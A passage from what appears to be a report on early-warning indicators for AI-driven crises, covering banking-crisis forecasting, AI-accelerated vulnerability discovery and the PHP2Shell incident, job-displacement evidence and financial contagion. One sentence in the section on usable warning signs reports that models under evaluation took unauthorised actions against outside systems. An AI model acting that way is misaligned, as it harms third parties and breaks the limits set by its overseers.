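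### The record in banking crises

Banking indicators did somewhat better. Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, used the same threshold method, which they trace to Kaminsky and Reinhart (1999). They reasoned that crises tend to follow long booms in which credit and asset prices both grow unusually fast, so an alarm required the credit gap and a similar gap in asset prices to exceed their thresholds at the same time. They set the thresholds on data from 18 industrial countries between 1980 and 2003, then tested them on data from 2004 to 2008.

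On the earlier data, a version using credit and share prices caught 77 percent of crises with a false alarm rate of 4 percent, but it failed to warn of the 2008 crisis. A version that added property prices gave warnings for several countries, including the United States. Borio and Drehmann added those prices when the crisis was already under way, so this was not a pure forecast, although earlier work had named property prices as important and left them out for lack of data. Both versions missed countries whose banks lost money on foreign investments while their own economies showed no boom. Missing harm that comes from elsewhere is a serious gap for anyone trying to anticipate cascades.

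Such results are also imprecise. The earlier data included only 13 crises, so catching one more would have raised the hit rate by 7.7 percentage points. With so few cases and so many possible indicators, a researcher can easily find a combination that fits the past by luck. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* attributes the field's frequent failures on new data partly to this kind of overfitting. More complicated methods have not reliably solved the problem. *Are Crises Predictable?* (2020) cites work in which machine learning beat older methods on Turkish currency crises, but also a broad comparison in which ordinary logistic regression performed well on new banking crises and machine learning still needed improvement.

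### Why AI is harder

Financial researchers had few crises to learn from, and there are no past cases of AI setting off a cascade across several domains. Without such cases, nobody can measure how often an indicator would catch one. Researchers could measure its false alarm rate using only quiet years, but they would need many of them. Ten quiet years without an alarm would still be compatible with an annual false alarm rate of about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1 percent would take about 300 quiet years without an alarm. Thirty countries could accumulate those in a decade, but only if their errors were independent, which is doubtful when they all use the same few AI models.

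Trends are also hard to establish. Borio and Drehmann required at least ten years of data before they calculated a gap, and ChatGPT became available only in late 2022. Statistics on employment and trust go back much further, but the older data come from a period when AI had little influence on either.

The relationship between an indicator and harm can also change as the technology changes. Berg and Pattillo raise a similar problem in finance, where a model built on countries that restricted capital flows might not work once capital could move freely. For AI, a fall in job advertisements might once have signalled a general slump, but it could come to mean firms were using AI agents for new work while keeping their existing staff. The same fall would then indicate a different harm, with a different lead time.

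An indicator can become harder to evaluate and less reliable once governments use it. If they respond to alarms and prevent the crises, later researchers will find alarms that no crisis followed and may conclude that the indicator was useless. Companies can also adjust what they report once they know officials are watching a particular number.

Looking for critical slowing down doesn't require past cases, but AI complicates this method too. In the equation for variance, doubling the typical size of the shocks raises the variance fourfold, almost exactly as much as raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9. If AI helps attackers cause larger outages, payment volumes will fluctuate more even if the payment system recovers as quickly as before. Autocorrelation can distinguish larger shocks from slower recovery, since it stays at 0.5 when only the shocks grow, but estimating it takes a long series of measurements.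 Daily payments data might provide one within months, whereas an annual survey of trust would take decades.

Testing one link at a time partly makes up for the lack of cases. For example, ordinary outages happen often enough for researchers to study how missed payments affect household debt, even if AI had nothing to do with the outages. These tests can show whether an indicator works for that link, but not whether several links will fail together.

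An alarm reported honestly would therefore come with a wide range of probabilities. Suppose the yearly chance of a crisis is between 0.5 and 5 percent, the hit rate is between 40 and 80 percent, and the false alarm rate is between 5 and 20 percent. The chance of a crisis after an alarm would then be between 1 and 46 percent. Only the false alarm rate can be estimated much more precisely before the first crisis, which is a good reason to start recording indicators, with their thresholds fixed in advance, while conditions are quiet.

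## Cyber threats and their effects on finance and public services

An observatory could test some cyber indicators within months, rather than the decades needed for rare events like banking crises, because attackers probe computers every day. Security firms record these attempts with decoy servers, which nobody has a legitimate reason to visit. Giving enough warning is harder, because in several large cases in 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw within a day of a fix becoming available, or before a fix existed.

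### How AI speeds up the search for flaws

The most dangerous software flaws let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer over the internet. Someone who suspects such a flaw still has to find a way to exploit it.

PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, illustrates how AI can shorten that work. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed in 2024 that PHP might corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at a particular moment. Nobody found a way to exploit the flaw. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, making servers easier to crash or requiring changes to many extensions. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a structural failure.

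On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP, and twelve days later it reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Calif was working under an OpenAI programme, so the two teams may have had similar tools, which would make the coincidence less surprising. But attackers can get similar tools too, and a flaw that two teams report on the same day is unlikely to stay secret for long.

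Faster discovery also creates more work for the people who fix vulnerabilities. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a team member reads each one and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026).

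Suppose a team can check ten vulnerability reports a week and receives eight. If AI raises the number received to 14, the backlog grows by four a week, and after six months 104 reports are waiting. A new report then waits more than ten weeks unless somebody recognises it as urgent. AI can therefore lengthen the time between discovery and repair even if attackers do not use it.

### The race between repair and attack

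A security update protects only the machines that install it, and publishing it can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. The developers of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, published such an update on 17 July 2026. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports that the company's decoys recorded the first probe at 08:12 UTC the next morning and mass exploitation within 48 hours of the update.

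A simple model shows why a day or two matters. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a repair every h days, and attackers have a working attack d days after the repair becomes public. The share of machines still exposed at that point is

exposed share = 2<sup>−d/h</sup>

If half of the unrepaired machines install a repair every 10 days, attackers who need 30 days to prepare an attack will find one machine in eight still exposed. Attackers who need two days will find 87 percent exposed, nearly seven times as many. To reduce that share to one in eight, half of the unrepaired machines would have to install the repair every 16 hours.

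Whether self-copying malware spreads can depend on the share of machines that are vulnerable. Suppose each infected machine would infect five others if every machine were vulnerable. If 87 percent are vulnerable, each infects about 4.4 others and the outbreak grows, but if only 12.5 percent are, each infects about 0.6 and the outbreak dies out.

Software makers can reduce the number of exposed machines by giving a security fix to large hosting companies before publishing it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. If those companies run 60 percent of the machines and all install the fix early, the share of machines still exposed after two days falls from 87 to 35 percent.

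This works only if attackers don't start first. In April 2026 attackers probed a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, 17 days before its maker disclosed it, according to the dates in rfxn's *CVE-2026-41940 (cPanel/WHM SessionScribe)* (2026). Attackers tried the PHP flaws four days before the repair. Like the ecologists' records of collapses, these cases are a biased sample, because they became well known only after attackers used the flaws.

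### From a shared flaw to payments and hospitals

Suppose five payment providers each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same month is one in ten billion. If all five run the same software, and a flaw in it has a 1 percent chance of stopping them together that month, the chance that all five fail is at least 1 percent.

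Kotidis and Schreft found after a real attack that when a provider stops operating, banks that never used it can run short of incoming money. Even without an attack, a precautionary shutdown at a shared provider could disrupt many firms at once, as UK Finance, a banking trade body, notes in its summary of a Bank of England report.

The WannaCry worm of May 2017 disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel appointments and, in some places, divert ambulances. About two months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. The attack did not involve modern AI, but it shows how one flaw in widely used software can interrupt medical care in many places on the same day.

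It is less certain that such disruption would lead to a loss of public confidence. Ransomware attacks in 2023 on the financial software supplier ION and the American arm of the Chinese bank ICBC disrupted other firms but did not endanger financial stability, and the IMF had found no significant bank run after a cyberattack. The Bank of England reported that the systems that process Britain's payments and trades supported markets without disruption in the year to February 2026, though it says AI amplifies cyber threats and dependence on suppliers. The financial system has so far absorbed these shocks, but none of them stopped several major providers at once.

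### The Financial Stability Board's warning

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities around the world. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meetings on 31 August and 1 September 2026. According to the FSB's summary of the letter, he warned that the most advanced AI could alter the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across whole markets (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He was particularly concerned because firms rely on "highly concentrated third-party service providers", as the letter is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

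The Financial Stability Board's press release calls AI's potential effect on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". This seems to mean the most immediate concern about advanced AI, since the letter also covers a possible market crash and fragile government debt. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, and Seers, writing for Reuters, went further and described it as the most immediate concern for the global financial system.

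Martin reports that Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of AI models, and asked financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". According to Seers, Bailey also said that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. The warning deserves weight because the FSB's members supervise the firms concerned. But it is a judgement about what could happen, and the published summaries include no probability or date.

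### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Seven weeks after the letter, two related PHP flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, tested how much anyone could learn from such a threat as it developed.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP2Shell vulnerabilities on 17 October. The attempt was evidence that someone outside the group preparing the fix might know the details. The press did not report it until 22 October, so outside observers could not have drawn any conclusion from it on the day it happened.

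On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Observers could tell from these that a serious fix was coming, but not whether attackers could exploit the flaws. The PHP project brought the release forward to 21 October. That day the security firm WatchTowr reported attempts to exploit both flaws, but did not establish how many organisations had been compromised, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many server operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). An urgent warning was reasonable because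 most of the web had a flaw that attackers were trying to exploit, and few servers had been repaired.

*PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reported that there had been millions of attempts by 22 October. A day later, *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the attackers as having "limited success". An observer who counted only attempts would have become more alarmed even though confirmed damage remained small.

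Around 26 October, the security analyst Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but of no breach at a real organisation. None of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work, though Sanabria expected a working one eventually. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reported no mass exploitation. This did not establish that organisations were safe. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to attack targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network linked to the US government.

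In November, the PHP project patched seven more critical flaws. One remained from October because the original fix was incomplete, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

It is unclear whether the October warning was a false alarm. Irei asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits coordinated disclosure with preventing many break-ins but also thinks people were lucky that the flaws were difficult to exploit. The warning succeeded if the repairs prevented a disaster, but much of the emergency work was unnecessary if most criminals could not have used the flaws anyway. Comparing servers repaired early with similar ones repaired late would help distinguish between these explanations.

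### The outages of November 2026

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that outages had hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) between 11 and 17 November. In the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

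After the first outage, an observer had no reason to suspect anything unusual. By the fifth, a coordinated attack, a shared technical cause and coincidence were all worth considering. Coincidence is more plausible if large outages are common. If they occur independently and average one a week, five or more will fall in the same week about once every five years. If they average two a week, this will happen nearly three times a year. An observer would therefore need to count ordinary outages, using the same definition of "large" throughout, before treating the cluster as a warning.

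The evidence suggested that AI played a partial, indirect role. Organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break working systems. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the NSA's outage, while Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage. The risk of breaking systems complicates the advice to install repairs faster. A hospital that installs an update without testing it may avoid an attack but lose its records system for a day.

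To find out whether hurried repairs caused the other outages, an observer would need each organisation's record of what it changed just before the failure. Even then, a repair shortly before an outage could be a coincidence. If 80 percent of all large organisations had installed security updates that week, about four of the five that failed would have installed them even if the updates were harmless. The observer would also have to compare the five with organisations that kept running. By 17 November, an outsider could reasonably conclude only that repairs were one plausible common cause and that nobody had found evidence of an attack.

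### Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

The PHP case also supports a more hopeful view. As far as anyone knows, defenders using AI found the working attack first, 67 days before the earliest recorded attempt to use it. They could examine the code without rushing, choose when to publish and give large hosting companies a head start. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, so repairing them removed an existing danger. If AI helps defenders fix many old flaws, the present rush of repairs could be temporary and leave software safer.

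The main objection is that finding a flaw does not repair the machines that contain it. Sanabria notes that old routers, storage devices and business equipment also contain PHP. Many of their owners do not know this, although the danger is low if strangers cannot reach the device over the internet. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that many servers were running outdated versions. Whittaker adds that bug reports to PHP are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. November's seven further flaws, including the incomplete fix, suggest that removing the old flaws will take more than one round.

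In the model, the exposed share does not change if AI divides both d (the time attackers need) and h (the time it takes half the machines to install a fix) by the same number. The dispute is about which falls faster. In the WordPress case d was at most two days, while h depends on testing, staffing and old equipment, which AI can do less to change. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI favours defenders in organisations that can update everything centrally, and attackers elsewhere. Concentration therefore has opposite effects, because one large hosting company can protect millions of websites in an afternoon, but its failure would take them all offline.

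### Usable warning signs

Four kinds of measurement could give some warning of a cascade. The lead times below are rough estimates based on the cases above, because nobody has measured the hit rates or false alarm rates of these warning signs.

| Warning sign | Approximate lead time | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier concentration | Years | Suppliers and their customers; financial regulators have part of it |
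| Tests of what AI models can do | Weeks to months | AI developers and government or independent testers |
| Repair backlogs | Days to months | Software teams, hosting companies and firms that scan the internet |
| Time from disclosure to first attack | A day or less for one flaw, months for a trend | Cloud companies and security firms with decoy servers |

Supplier concentration shows where a failure would spread, but not when one will happen. PHP ran most of the web for years before October 2026. British financial regulators are collecting more of the relevant data. *Operational incident and third party reporting incidents*, a summary of the Financial Conduct Authority's new rules, lists reporting requirements for all authorised firms and payment providers. Because incident reports arrive after the harm, regulators could use them to trace how failures spread, but rarely to prevent the failure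 being reported.

Tests of AI models can reveal a new ability before criminals have it. The test results can also stay secret, as with recent findings about cryptography. Testing also carries risks. Martin notes that models under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions against outside systems.

A growing backlog of bug reports may mean that software has become more dangerous, or only that people are using AI to send in more worthless reports. The number of confirmed flaws still awaiting repair would be more informative. The average time from disclosure to first attack would exaggerate the danger if it included only exploited flaws, so researchers should also track the share of serious flaws that nobody exploits.

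The signs are more useful together. On 11 August, PHP's maintainers knew of a demonstrated attack on software that much of the web used, and they had not finished a fix. This gave them about ten weeks' warning before the release, while the public had about a day. But a public alarm in August would have helped attackers find the flaw. The warning was useful only to people who could keep it confidential and act on it. That included the largest hosting companies, but not a hospital or shop running its own server.

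## Job displacement and economic instability

Governments publish the main figures on jobs and incomes on a fixed timetable, whereas warnings about software flaws may have to stay secret. The difficulty is identifying what causes changes in these figures. Economists agree that hiring has slowed in the United States but disagree about whether AI is responsible, partly because reports of "jobs lost to AI" often mix several things.

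### Exposure, job loss, hiring and pay

An occupation is exposed to AI if AI could do some of its tasks or speed them up. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 24 percent of clerical tasks are highly exposed, but this does not mean that 24 percent of clerks will lose their jobs. An accountant whose software drafts her reports is exposed whether her firm dismisses her, gives her other work or takes on more clients.

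Displacement means that an employer dismisses a worker. Slower hiring can shrink a workforce just as much without dismissals. If 10 of a firm's 100 employees leave in a year and it replaces only five, it will have 95 at the end of the year, and the people harmed are the applicants it would once have hired. Separately, pay can fall behind prices even while everyone keeps their job.

Slower hiring mostly hurts people looking for a first job. Among displaced workers, however, those aged 35 and over are suffering most, and finding a new job takes about five weeks longer, according to Goldman Sachs research reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An observer who tracked only recent graduates would miss these older workers.

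### The feared loop

In the feared loop, companies replace workers with AI, and people who have lost their income spend less. Shops and restaurants then sell less and cut their own costs, partly by automating more. Let d be the number of jobs that AI displaces, n the number of new jobs that it creates, and m the number of further jobs lost through lower spending for each job lost. Then

total job loss = (d − n) / (1 − m)

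Suppose AI displaces 100 workers and each lost job leads to another 0.3 lost jobs through reduced spending (m = 0.3). With no new jobs, the total loss is about 143. With 80 new jobs, it is about 29. With 110, employment rises by about 14 because the newly employed spend more. This spending loop amplifies a change in employment but doesn't determine its direction, so the main dispute is about how many new jobs appear (n). If the 110 new jobs arrive three years after the layoffs, employment first falls by about 143.

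Three forces could raise n. The first is new tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found direct evidence of these in Denmark, where about 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks when their employers did nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17 percent had when their employers promoted them. The tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for its use. These users already had jobs, so their new tasks don't count as new jobs.

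Lower prices are the second force. If AI makes legal advice cheaper to provide and companies pass the savings on, clients can buy more of it or spend the money elsewhere. If companies keep the savings as profit, the effect on jobs depends on what the owners do with the money, and wealthy shareholders usually spend a smaller share of extra income than laid-off workers would have.

The third is investment, so far the easiest to see. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP. Building the data centres employs people, but only until construction is finished.

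The best evidence for the loop concerns the step in which struggling companies automate. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found in decades of data that automation displaces few workers when the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during expansions but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not return to its earlier level. In 25 occupations that past technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

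Briggs concludes that AI could amplify the business cycle. In the equation, a recession would raise m. If m rose from 0.3 to 0.6, a net loss of 20 jobs would grow to 50 instead of 29. In this version, something other than AI can start the slowdown, which AI then worsens. The evidence that AI layoffs could start a recession by themselves is much weaker.

### An American and a Danish study

Two of the most careful studies seem to contradict each other. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to compare young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen revised the study in August 2026 and summarised the results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Humlum and Vestergaard instead compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar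 ones that had not.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Data | US payroll records of millions of workers, to June 2026 | Danish surveys, the latest covering 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, linked to official records to December 2024 |
| Comparison | More exposed and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters in 11 exposed occupations |
| Main result | Employment at ages 22–25 in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace | No measurable effect on average earnings or hours; effects above 2% ruled out |
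| Main weakness | Exposed occupations may differ in other ways | Misses effects that reach adopters and non-adopters alike |

The 19 percent figure is a relative gap, not a 19 percent fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore at 0.89 / 1.10, or 81 percent, of the level it would have reached if it had kept pace. About half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread displacement across the economy. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more, and base pay changed little.

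The gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025, so it has kept growing. It remains when technology firms are excluded, and employment is steady or rising in occupations where AI is mostly used to assist workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates did not explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well, and the gap kept widening well after rates peaked.

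But they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before most people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The Brookings Institution review *Research on AI and the labor market* was more sceptical, and concluded that claims of harm to particular groups were premature.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline. For example, if employment of young accountants falls by 10 percent both at firms that encourage chatbot use and at firms that do not, the estimated effect of adoption is zero.

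Something other than AI could have caused the decline, or AI could have reduced hiring at both kinds of firm, for example because employers stopped recruiting in case they needed fewer people later. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. It also ends in December 2024, when most of the tools were chatbots that acted only when prompted. Companies have since begun running agents that complete long tasks with little supervision, so the study, though strong evidence about the first two years, is weak evidence about 2026.

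The two studies are compatible. AI may have reduced openings for beginners without affecting most workers' earnings, although neither study proves that it reduced those openings.

### How far forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree far more than these studies do. Cecchetti and colleagues compare two estimates of how much AI will add to the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). The economist Daron Acemoglu expects 0.05 to 0.06 percentage points a year over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect about 0.7. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by about 0.6 percent on the first estimate and about 7 percent on the second.

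Humlum and Vestergaard contrast Acemoglu's caution with a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment of 4.0 percent in November 2026 counts against the early end of that timeline, but the five years have not passed.

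Goldman's estimates fall in between. It assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent and estimates that up to 9 percent of workers could be displaced during the transition, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3 percent. In 2025 its central estimate was that 6 to 7 percent would be displaced, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. Both estimates assume the same productivity gain, so the difference between them comes from other choices in the calculation.

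### The American figures in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because people left the labour market, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. People who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed, so the rate can fall without anyone finding a job. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so average real pay fell.

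Layoffs were rare. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the fewest since 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). An economist warned in EconoTimes' *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969* (2026) that the Thanksgiving holiday may have distorted that figure, but the four-week average was also low, at 194,000.

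Goldman counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. It also estimated that construction employment connected with data centres had risen 319,000 above the wider construction trend since 2022. Lichtenberg warns against comparing the two figures. The layoff count omits hiring freezes and posts that employers leave empty. The construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend, and the jobs are temporary. The difference between the two figures is therefore not a measure of how many jobs AI has created.

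Companies' explanations for job cuts are also unreliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers is very unlikely to have fallen thirtyfold in five months. The firm's Andy Challenger has pointed out that companies may be spending the money for a job on AI even if AI isn't doing the work. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres can truthfully blame AI, but slowing automation would not have saved those jobs.

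Workers' share of national income is at a record low on two different measures. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure was 52.8 percent in the second quarter. Workers' share can fall even when their pay rises. If workers and owners each start with half of all income, and workers' income grows by 3 percent while owners' grows by 8 percent, workers' share falls to 48.8 percent.

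### Why the figures fit two stories

Economists disagreed about how strong the November report was. Rainey quotes one who called it "awesomely strong", because an economy near full employment has few people left to hire, and another who called it "shockingly weak". The wider figures are just as ambiguous.

| Figure | If an AI shock is coming | If this is an ordinary slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring has stalled | Employers use AI instead of recruiting | High interest rates and inflation discourage expansion |
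| Unemployment is 4.0% | Discouraged workers have stopped looking | Nearly everyone who wants a job has one |
| Few companies blame AI for layoffs | They are waiting for a recession to automate | AI was a fashionable excuse in the spring |
| Labour's share is at a record low | Income from AI goes mainly to owners | A decline that began in 2001 is continuing |
| Data-centre construction is booming | Those jobs will disappear if investment stops | New technology is creating work, as it has before |

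The figures in the table do little to show which explanation is right, because they are about as likely under either. The long decline in labour's share of national income is a good example. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve noted that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Generative AI cannot explain the first two decades of that decline, though it could be prolonging it.

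Comparisons between groups are more informative than national totals. If high interest rates alone explained weak hiring, they would have to affect young workers in AI-exposed occupations more than young workers elsewhere, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of that. There is also some evidence that AI's effects are spreading. Goldman's August research found them in a narrow set of industries, but by late October it found them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. This evidence somewhat favours AI as an explanation for weak hiring, but it suggests slow erosion more than a sudden shock. Goldman estimated the net effect at about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June.

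Both stories could also come true. The Federal Reserve was widely expected to raise interest rates on 9 December, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). If higher rates caused an ordinary recession, Briggs's historical evidence suggests that companies would use it to automate. It would then be hard to tell how many of the job losses were due to AI.

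### How trouble could come through finance

A financial crisis could also set off such a recession. Cecchetti and colleagues examined AI's role in financial crises in a December 2025 report for the Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that oversees the financial system as a whole. They argue that AI mostly amplifies existing weaknesses in finance, such as debt, shared exposures and a reliance on money that depositors can withdraw at once.

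If many investors use similar models, the models may recommend similar purchases and later recommend selling at the same time. Debt makes the resulting fall in prices worse. Suppose a fund has 10 of its own capital, has borrowed 90 to hold shares worth 100, and keeps its holdings at ten times its capital. If prices fall by 2 percent, its shares are worth 98 and its capital is 8. It can then hold only 80 in shares, so it has to sell 18. One fund selling this much has little effect on the market, but if most funds do it on the same day, prices fall again and they all have to sell more.

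Dependence on a few AI suppliers is a second danger. New competitors face enormous costs, and a bank may not be able to switch quickly if its supplier fails or suffers a cyberattack. Cecchetti and colleagues also point out that people quickly abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A flaw in one widely used model could lead many firms to distrust their positions and sell, even if the model kept working.

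The third danger is speed, because faster trading leaves less time to recognise a mistake, and depositors with AI tools could move their money sooner. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest wider use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, and changes to the capital and ready cash that banks must hold. Central banks might also need to lend much faster and to more kinds of institution.

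They explain how these mechanisms could work but do not estimate how likely a crisis is. The evidence they cite on actual use is less alarming. In surveys from 2024 and early 2025, European banks used AI mostly for customer support, fraud detection, preventing money laundering and sorting clients into groups, while asset managers used it mainly to support human decisions. Use may have grown since then. Similar models acting alike are a plausible danger to markets, but nobody has shown that the danger is already large.

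The AI industry is a source of financial risk. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes how investors first worried that AI would not work well enough to repay its cost, then that it worked so well that it would ruin software companies. By September they were worried about inflated share prices and circular financing. Goldman expects AI investment to rise from 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8 percent in 2028. Investment in earlier technological booms peaked at 2 to 5 percent of GDP, so the forecast is within the historical range, but railways and the internet attracted too much investment even though they were useful.

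If investors lost confidence in AI, companies could cancel data centres, and construction workers would lose their jobs without having been replaced by AI. Other firms might respond to the slowdown by automating, so disappointment with AI as an investment could speed up its use at work. Briggs's research supports the link between slowdowns and automation, but nobody has measured how strong the earlier steps would be.

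### Which figures would move first

The first figures to move would depend on the kind of trouble. The delays below are those of American data in late 2026.

| Series | What it would show early | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Loss of confidence in AI investment | Seconds |
| New claims for unemployment benefit | A wave of layoffs | Five days after the week ends |
| Monthly jobs report | A general fall in employment | About a week after the month ends, then revisions |
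| Payroll records by age and occupation | Less hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Several weeks |
| Labour's share of income | Income moving from workers to owners | About two months after the quarter ends |

In a financial shock, share prices would move first, but they often fall without a recession following. If AI displaces workers gradually, the best candidate for an early indicator is hiring of young people in exposed occupations, which has already declined, although benefit claims have also fallen. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks this hiring using ADP's records, updated monthly, and presents it as a possible leading indicator for the wider economy. No wider fall in employment has followed, so its predictive value is unknown.

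Data on benefit claims arrive quickly but could miss much of the displacement. In June, Briggs said Goldman's estimate of 9 percent displacement amounts to 15 million workers over a decade, or about 29,000 a week if spread evenly. Even if all of them claimed benefits, weekly claims would rise from the current average of 194,000 to 223,000. *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) shows that claims have been within a range that includes this figure, roughly 200,000 to 240,000, for most of the period since 2022. If a recession concentrated 5 million of the displacements in one year, weekly claims would rise to about 290,000, which would be unmistakable, but only after the layoffs had begun.

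The monthly jobs report is prompt but imprecise. On 6 November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported a gain of 165,000 jobs for October. Four weeks later, the bureau lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. The average revision of 39,000 a month was more than three times Goldman's estimate of AI's monthly effect. An effect as small as Goldman's estimate could therefore be real and still not show up in the first national estimate.

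The most useful series for attribution would combine timely payroll records with the kind of information the Danish study had on which firms use AI. The US Census Bureau already surveys businesses about AI, and 25 percent of establishments now report using it. But the bureau broadened the question in November 2025, so earlier answers are not directly comparable. Linking the survey responses to monthly payrolls would let researchers check within weeks whether hiring was falling faster at firms that use AI, although it would miss any effect on firms that don't.

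## Loss of public trust and authoritarian drift

Nobody can count trust or freedom the way statistics offices count jobs every month. The two can move in opposite directions, although people often treat their loss as one problem.

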